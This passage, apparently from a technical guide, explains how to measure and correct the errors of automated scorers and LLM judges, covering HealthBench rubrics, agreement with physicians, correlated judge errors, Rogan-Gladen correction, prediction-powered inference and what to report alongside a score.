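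A cited page can also support a statement that is wrong. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI Overviews that Google showed for 3,481 health questions. The share of statements that the cited pages supported had almost no correlation (0.01) with the overviews' accuracy and completeness, as judged by physician-written criteria.

### HealthBench and weighted criteria

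Those criteria came from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* gives the number of distinct criteria as 48,562. Physicians wrote a separate list for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. With $w_i$ as the points for criterion $i$, the score is

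$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ met}} w_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}.$$

Suppose someone with a cold asks about taking antibiotics left over from an old prescription. The first criterion below is from HealthBench, and the others are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that call for a doctor | +5 | Not met | Met |
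| Suggests ways to relieve the cold | +3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends keeping the antibiotics for next time | −8 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 10/15 = 67% | 7/15 = 47% |

Response 2 contains everything the physicians wanted but loses more than half its points for one piece of bad advice. FActScore weights every fact equally, so it can't give a serious error extra weight. A response that met only the last criterion would score −53%, although HealthBench sets a model's average to zero if it is negative.

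Rubrics also detect omissions. Google's overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even on the accuracy criteria, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for errors, so a claim checker would have missed most of the losses.

Specific criteria found errors that a general one missed. HealthBench checked overviews for factual errors in general, and 93.4% passed. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named particular wrong or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. Some of these overviews had passed the general check.

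### How well the grader agrees with physicians

HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' using *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts so that a grader can't do well just by giving the more common one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives the original result as 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples and obtained 0.707, against 0.681 for physicians compared with each other.

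Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in this data as met. A grader that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44, so 0.71 is much better, but it still leaves many disputed verdicts. Physicians also disagreed with each other on 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones.

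Missing details or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer questions should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

Graders can also disagree because of how a response is worded. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that disputes often involved plausible responses that left an important point implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. If a criterion requires a response to explain when to seek urgent care, physicians may disagree about whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" meets it. Stating the required threshold in the criterion would settle such cases.

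### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can penalise a good answer that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. *RubricBench* (2026), a comparison of human and machine-written rubrics, includes an impossible programming request. The human rubric rewarded a response for recognising that the request was impossible. A model-written rubric checked for ordinary features of a solution, so it penalised a correct refusal for containing no code and rewarded a false solution. People can make the same mistake when they write criteria before seeing any responses. As with missing reference answers, reading some low-scoring responses can reveal the problem.

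Many teams now have a language model write the criteria because experts are expensive. Two of the methods in *RubricBench* produced more than 13 criteria per question on average, but machine-written rubrics still missed critical requirements. The best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, and it started from general criteria that people had chosen. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates how such rubrics fail when a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked or a vague one lets a wrong answer pass.

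These faults affect the verdicts considerably. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved the judges' accuracy by 27% on average. According to the survey, a poor rubric can be worse than none.

Examples help a model write better rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) shows the model existing rubrics for similar questions, which brought the resulting scores closer to those from human rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) tests draft rubrics on sample responses and keeps those that separate good responses from bad ones, but it still recommends that experts always review the final rubrics. This seems a sensible compromise, since reviewing a draft takes much less time than writing a rubric from scratch.

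Human rubrics tend to reward length. About 70% of the HealthBench criteria in the AI Overviews study award points. An extra paragraph may meet one of these, and it loses points only if it contains an error that the physicians listed, so irrelevant text usually goes unpenalized. The correlation between an overview's length and its score was weak (0.14), and some longer overviews were probably better. Still, LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, which collects published scores, tracks a length-adjusted score where available. Giving every model the same word limit would be a simpler precaution.

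### Judges that repeat one another's errors

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether adding more judges corrects mistakes in marking criteria. They used three inexpensive language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. All five judged 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, drawn from HealthBench and six other benchmarks with human labels.

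Rao and Callison-Burch picked out 84 of Jev's most confident errors, all on criteria with a rating scale. The three language models gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models also repeated most of these errors.

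A panel of judges therefore helped little. Taking the median verdict never gave a statistically significant improvement over the most accurate single judge. Keeping the decision model's confident verdicts and sending the rest to a language model often reduced costs. With inexpensive language models, however, this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight.

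Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On benchmarks with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. On most of the benchmarks, the judges also read a rubric rewritten by Rao and Callison-Burch, while the raters had followed the original instructions. If the rewritten rubric left out conventions from those instructions, every judge could miss them in the same way. Adding a sample response for each rating might then help more than adding another judge.

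### Research reports and unreliable experts

Expert labels can be unreliable even when the experts work in their own field. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training proposed questions from their own research areas, then checked claims in the resulting research reports, which AI agents had compiled from many sources. Among these claims, the team hid test claims with known answers, mostly sentences with a planted error, such as a reversed cause or an exaggerated conclusion. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

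That result is worse than it seems, because 120 of the 143 test claims contained a planted error. If the test counted only whether claims were marked supported or unsupported, marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, and the specialists must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors. They may well be more accurate on ordinary claims, since 73% of those were supported and accepting a claim was usually right.

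The specialists did much better at reviewing someone else's work. In Huang and colleagues' *audit-then-score* procedure, an AI checker that disagrees with a label has to submit evidence. If a specialist decides that this evidence is stronger than the reason already on record, the team corrects the label before scoring the checker. Over three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. In one analysis of these decisions, specialists corrected their mistakes on 22.4% of the test claims after seeing a correct checker, while a wrong checker misled them on only 2.8%. The three rounds took about a third of the total expert time.

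Huang and colleagues used the corrected labels to compare automatic checkers, all running on GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims recognised |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

About 59% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been more accurate than using SAFE. SAFE relies on the short extracts in search results, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread through a whole paper. DeepFact-Eval, the team's checker, reads the documents and generates follow-up questions about details. It costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

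The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because versions of it proposed label changes in two of the three audit rounds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can adapt a benchmark to a checker's style. DeepFact-Eval's results on older datasets are better evidence, since it played no part in labelling them. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench. It can't settle a claim that the published literature doesn't address or contradicts itself on, because that would require new experiments.

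## Testing a scorer against people and correcting its scores

A scorer's error rates on one benchmark are a poor guide to its error rates on another, so anyone scoring a new set of models should test the scorer on those models' responses. The test takes a few hundred human labels, which can also be used to correct the scores.

### Choosing the responses

The sample needs responses from every model in the comparison, because a scorer may be harsher on some models than on others. Random sampling works but uses many labels on easy cases. Labels are usually more informative where two scorers, such as exact match and a model-based matcher, disagree, so it makes sense to oversample those responses, as long as the calculation corrects for the oversampling.

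Suppose a matcher and a second scorer agree on 900 of a model's 1,000 responses and disagree on the other 100. People label 100 responses from each group and find that the matcher was wrong on two where the scorers agreed and 40 where they disagreed. The matcher was wrong on 21% of the labelled responses, but each label from the larger group represents nine responses. The estimate for the whole set is therefore 2 × 9 + 40 = 58 errors, or 5.8%. The false-rejection and false-acceptance rates need the same weights.

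Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, choose the sample differently, to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. They draw 20 random samples, measure how well the judge agrees with several other models on each, and have people label the sample on which this agreement is closest to its value on the full set. Across 15 datasets, the average error of the estimate was 18.7% lower than with random sampling, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels. Because the estimates can be biased and measure only agreement, the method is better suited to deciding whether to use a judge than to correcting its scores.

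When the model being scored is strong, the scorer's false acceptance rate is harder to measure than its false rejection rate because only the model's few wrong responses can be used to estimate it. If a model is right 90% of the time, 200 labeled responses will include about 20 wrong ones. If the scorer accepts two of those 20, the estimated false acceptance rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

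### Labelling them

At least two people should label each response independently, without knowing which model wrote it, how the scorer rated it or how anyone else labeled it. They need to use the same definition of correctness as the scorer. If the scorer is meant to check responses against a reference answer, people who check the facts instead will count errors in the reference as scorer errors.

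Hiding the scorer's verdict can make people miss errors. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, cite earlier work in which people found more translation errors, and agreed with each other more, when they could see automatic suggestions. Showing suggestions may be a good way to produce ratings, but it is not a good way to test the scorer that made them, because people may go along with the suggestions.

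The next step is to measure how well the human raters agree with each other, using kappa or a similar coefficient. If they agree poorly, the scorer's apparent errors may be the raters' own mistakes. Almaghout and colleagues compared separate rounds of human ratings of translations from English to German and Chinese to English. Agreement on the overall scores was well below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. When the task was to identify passages without any errors, the F1 between rounds was only 0.10. Labels this inconsistent can't be used to estimate a scorer's error rate precisely, so clearer instructions or an easier labelling task should come first.

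Once the labels are reliable enough, they show what share of each model's correct responses the scorer rejects and what share of its wrong responses the scorer accepts.

### Right order, wrong scores

Let $\theta$ be a model's true accuracy, $r$ the scorer's false-rejection rate and $a$ its false-acceptance rate. The scorer accepts most of the correct responses and some of the wrong ones, so the observed score is

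$$p = \theta(1-r) + (1-\theta)a.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Three models with different accuracies would get these scores:

| True accuracy | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The order is right and the correlation is perfect, but two of the three scores are wrong. This judge overrates every model below 75% and underrates every model above it. It also shrinks the gap between the best and worst models from 40 points to 24. In general, gaps shrink by the factor

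$$J = 1 - r - a,$$

known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that accepts wrong responses as often as correct ones. A high correlation with human rankings therefore doesn't show that a reported 84% means 84%.

The order is safe only because the judge has the same error rates for all three models.

### Correcting for the scorer's errors

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the true rate:

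$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - r - a}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

Suppose a scorer gives model X 70% and model Y 75%, and human labels show different error rates for the two.

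| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 70% | 75% |
| False rejections | 20% | 5% |
| False acceptances | 3% | 15% |
| Corrected score | (0.70 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 87% | (0.75 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 75% |

Correcting the scores reverses the ranking. Of 1,000 responses from X, 870 are correct, but the scorer rejects 174 of these and accepts only about four of the 130 wrong ones. For Y, it rejects about 38 correct responses and accepts about 38 wrong ones, so the errors cancel and Y's score needs no correction.

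These rates are invented but plausible. X's rates are the same as those of the yes-or-no judge in the study by Feng and colleagues. A scorer could easily treat Y differently from X if, for instance, Y's answers stay close to the wording of the references even when they are wrong.

Averaging the error rates over the two models would not have helped. With 12.5% false rejections and 9% false acceptances for both, the corrected scores are 78% for X and 84% for Y, so Y still leads, and by more than before. A shared correction subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same J, so as long as J is positive, it can widen the gaps between scores but cannot change their order.

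### How uncertainty widens the interval

The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. If people label $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong responses, and the scorer alone judges another $n$, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(1-r-a)^2}.$$

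The denominator makes a weak scorer costly. Halving J quadruples the variance for the same numerator.

With 1,000 automatic verdicts and 200 human labels per model, the 95% interval for X is 87% ± 7.7 points. The usual interval for its raw score, calculated as if the scorer were perfect, is ± 2.8. More automatic verdicts would help little, because even an unlimited number would leave X's interval at ± 6.8. The 12-point gap between X and Y has an interval of ± 9.6, so X is probably better. With only 100 labels per model, that interval would widen to ± 12.6 and include zero.

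Lee and colleagues tested their version of this interval on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and labels for a tenth of the pairs. The correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

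The correction can be less precise than using the human labels alone. If people label 200 of X's responses and find 87% correct, those labels alone give an interval of ± 4.7 points. The correction uses the same labels only to estimate the scorer's error rates and ignores what they show directly about X's accuracy. For a judge with equal rates of both errors, Lee and colleagues show that the correction can beat human labels alone only if those rates are below about 15%, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they describe as easier.

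### Combining labels with automatic scores

*Prediction-powered inference* keeps the direct evidence. It starts from the human labels and uses the scorer only to adjust for the luck of the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_L + \lambda\,(\bar s_U - \bar s_L).$$

Here $\bar y_L$ is the average human label, $\bar s_L$ is the scorer's average on the same responses, and $\bar s_U$ is its average on the unlabelled ones. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the scorer gets.

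Suppose people accept 87% of the labelled responses from X, while the scorer accepts 71% of the same responses and 70% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample seems slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate should come down a little. With $\lambda = 1$ it falls by one point, to 86%. The $\lambda$ that minimises the variance here is about 0.35, which gives 86.7%.

The scorer's errors don't bias this estimate, because they affect both averages in the bracket equally. If people label a random sample, the bracket averages zero over repeated samples for any fixed weight $\lambda$. If the scorer is useless, the best weight is zero, and the estimate uses only the human labels.

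The table compares the methods for X and Y, again with 1,000 automatic verdicts and 200 labels per model, assuming that the two models' responses are independent.

| Method | X | Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 70% ± 2.8 | 75% ± 2.7 | −5 ± 3.9 |
| Human labels alone | 87% ± 4.7 | 75% ± 6.0 | 12 ± 7.6 |
| Error-rate correction | 87% ± 7.7 | 75% ± 5.6 | 12 ± 9.6 |
| Prediction-powered | 87% ± 4.0 | 75% ± 4.1 | 12 ± 5.7 |

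The raw verdicts have the narrowest intervals and put the wrong model first.

Error-rate correction is still useful when the labels come from a different set of responses, such as last year's. Suppose 25% of the old responses were correct but 50% of the new ones are. The judge with 10% false rejections and 30% false acceptances accepts 45% of the old set and 60% of the new one. Prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = 1$ would give 25 + (60 − 45) = 40%, while the correction gives the correct value, (60 − 30) / 0.6 = 50%.

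That works only if the error rates are the same on both sets, and they could easily differ if a new model writes in a different style. They can also vary within one model's responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and one version lets them differ between groups of responses.

### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried these methods on real responses to MMLU-Pro questions. Two judges marked the responses of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead, in points, with 95% intervals:

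| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Both judges were much worse at judging Gemma's responses than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction increased the error because it divided −12.7 by 0.38, giving about −33. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence, but with a J so close to zero the intervals became useless. Only the prediction-powered estimates had the right sign, and they put the lead at almost three times its true size.

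In mathematics, both the raw verdicts and the shared correction put the wrong model ahead, even though J was moderate to high for both models and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma was ahead by 0.3 points, but the raw verdicts put it 4 to 5 points behind and the shared correction put it 6 to 9 points behind. None of the intervals for these gaps included zero. When two models are this close, small biases are enough to reverse their order.

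Fiedler recommends checking the difference in J before sharing a correction between models, but warns that a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. For example, X and Y have similar J values, 0.77 and 0.80, although the scorer is harsh on one and lenient with the other. Comparing the two error rates separately, as well as J, can reveal such differences.

### How many labels a scorer saves

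Prediction-powered inference suggests another way to rate a scorer, by the amount of human work it saves. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, do this for machine translation. For each passage, they take the difference between two systems' human scores, $Y_1 - Y_2$, and the difference between their metric scores, $F_1 - F_2$. With far more unlabelled passages than labelled ones, the share of labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the two,

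$$\text{saving} \approx \text{Corr}(Y_1 - Y_2,\; F_1 - F_2)^2,$$

averaged over all pairs of systems. Squaring is severe. A correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of the labels, and saving half of them takes a correlation of 0.71.

Gao and colleagues applied this to WMT data from 2022 to 2024. Here are the savings for five of their six datasets:

| Year and languages | Best metric | Its saving | chrF | BLEU |
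|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | MetricX | 15.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2022, English to Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 2022, Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2023, English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 2023, Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

A metric can rank systems well and still save almost no human labels. For Japanese to English, BLEU's average scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.94 with the human averages, but BLEU saved only 1.6% of the labels. The saving depends on how well a metric predicts human scores for individual passages, and averaging over a thousand passages hides how poorly it does this. The metrics here are several years old, and the language models that now lead WMT's rankings may save more.

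When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from the scores of GEMBA, the prompted language model, without any human labels, the intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding some human labels raised coverage to roughly 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human labels alone.

Good study design can save more human ratings than any of these metrics can. On all three 2022 datasets, the variance of the human-only comparison more than doubled on average when people rated different passages for the two systems instead of the same ones. In the 2023 data the increase was only 16% to 18%, but rating the same passages takes no extra work.

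Very small samples need a different significance test. In simulations with 20 labels, the standard prediction-powered test detected a nonexistent difference in up to 12.3% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the score differences to see how large a gap chance can produce, stayed close to 5%.

### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

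A better judge would further reduce the number of human labels needed, but the newest models are often at least as capable as any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can cut that number by more than half.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of its correct responses and 90% of its wrong ones. The squared correlation between verdicts and truth is then 0.39, so by the saving formula the judge saves 39% of the labels. If the model's accuracy and both of the judge's rates rise to 95%, the saving is 45%, and it approaches one half as they approach 100%. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the savings were even smaller than this limit.

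The limit should matter most for judges without a reference. A matcher with a reference is often more accurate than the model it judges, in which case the proof's condition does not hold.

### Replacing a human rater

When a project needs labels for individual items, there is no total to correct, and researchers must decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that coefficients such as kappa have no agreed cut-off for this decision. In their test, at least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's labels or that person's are closer to the others' labels.

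Suppose three people rate a response 4, 5 and 2, and the model rates it 4. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether that person or the model is closer to the other two. The model is closer than the person who gave 2, since the others gave 4 and 5. It is also closer than the person who gave 5, since the others gave 4 and 2. It ties with the person who gave 4. Repeating these comparisons over all the examples gives the probability that the model is at least as good as a randomly chosen person. The test then checks whether the model's labels are good enough to justify using it, given that they are cheaper than people's.

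Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, while step-by-step reasoning and combining several verdicts didn't bring similar gains. Nine out of ten is a generous count, because a dataset counted if any of the many combinations passed. When trying several judges, it is better to choose one on some of the labels and run the test on others.

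A model can also pass because the people are unreliable. If three people labelled at random, a model that labelled at random would do as well as any of them. Almaghout and colleagues report that the test becomes unreliable when human agreement is low, and their results include an example. Qwen3.5-397B agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other when finding passages without errors, but F1 was only 0.15 for the model and 0.10 for the people, so neither set of labels is good enough to use.

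### When competent people disagree

Some disagreements between raters come from a slip, such as a misread date, and a third person can settle them. But two careful people can read the Jordan question differently and disagree about response D, "2001", and a third vote only adds another opinion. Researchers call this *rating indeterminacy*, meaning that more than one verdict is defensible given the instructions and the response.

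Asking each person for a single verdict hides whether people disagree or find both verdicts defensible. Suppose 60 of 100 people mark D correct. Perhaps 60 are sure it is correct and 40 are sure it is wrong, or perhaps all 100 find both verdicts defensible and 60 pick "correct" when made to choose. The labels are identical, but a scorer that accepts D contradicts 40 people in the first case and nobody in the second. Letting people mark every verdict they could defend would distinguish the two cases.

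The formulas in this section don't resolve disagreement between raters. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disputes, and Gao and colleagues don't include rater disagreement in their variance. The "ground truth" in such a calculation depends on who the raters were and which rules they applied.

When people disagree about answers to factual questions, the best remedy is often a more specific question or grading rule. Where no rule seems right, it is better to report accuracy as a range than as a single number. If two people both accept 70 of 100 responses, both reject 18 and split on 12, the accuracy is between 70% and 82%. One can then estimate the scorer's error rates from the 88 responses they agreed on and list its verdicts on the other 12 separately. Dropping those 12 without mentioning them would probably make the scorer look more accurate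 than it is, since they are likely to be the hardest to score.

For matters of taste, the correct target for a scorer can be the share of people who prefer a response. If 60% of readers prefer one of two travel articles, a judge that gives that article a 60% chance of being preferred is more accurate than one that gives it 0% or 100%.

### What to publish with a score

A reader needs the following to decide how far to trust a score:

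1. **The scorer.** Its exact version and settings, the full prompt, and the rule that turns its output into a verdict.
2. **The references.** Their version, who or what wrote them, and any changes made after someone had seen the responses.
3. **The human labels.** How many there are for each model, how the responses were chosen, how well the labellers agreed, and what happened to disputed cases.
4. **The error rates.** False rejections and false acceptances for each model, with intervals.
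5. **The calculation.** Whether the score is raw or corrected, by what method, and whether models share error rates.
6. **The interval.** One for each score and one for each gap between models, with the sources of uncertainty that it covers, such as the choice of questions, the human labels and repeated runs of the judge.

Fiedler's checklist for model judges includes most of the statistical items. If the error rates look bad, it also advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the estimator with the most favourable result.

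The main facts fit in a few lines, such as these for model X: "We estimate that 87% of responses were correct (95% interval 83% to 91%), using a prediction-powered estimate from 1,000 automatic verdicts and 200 human labels. The raw score was 70%. The scorer rejected 20% of correct responses and accepted 3% of wrong ones."
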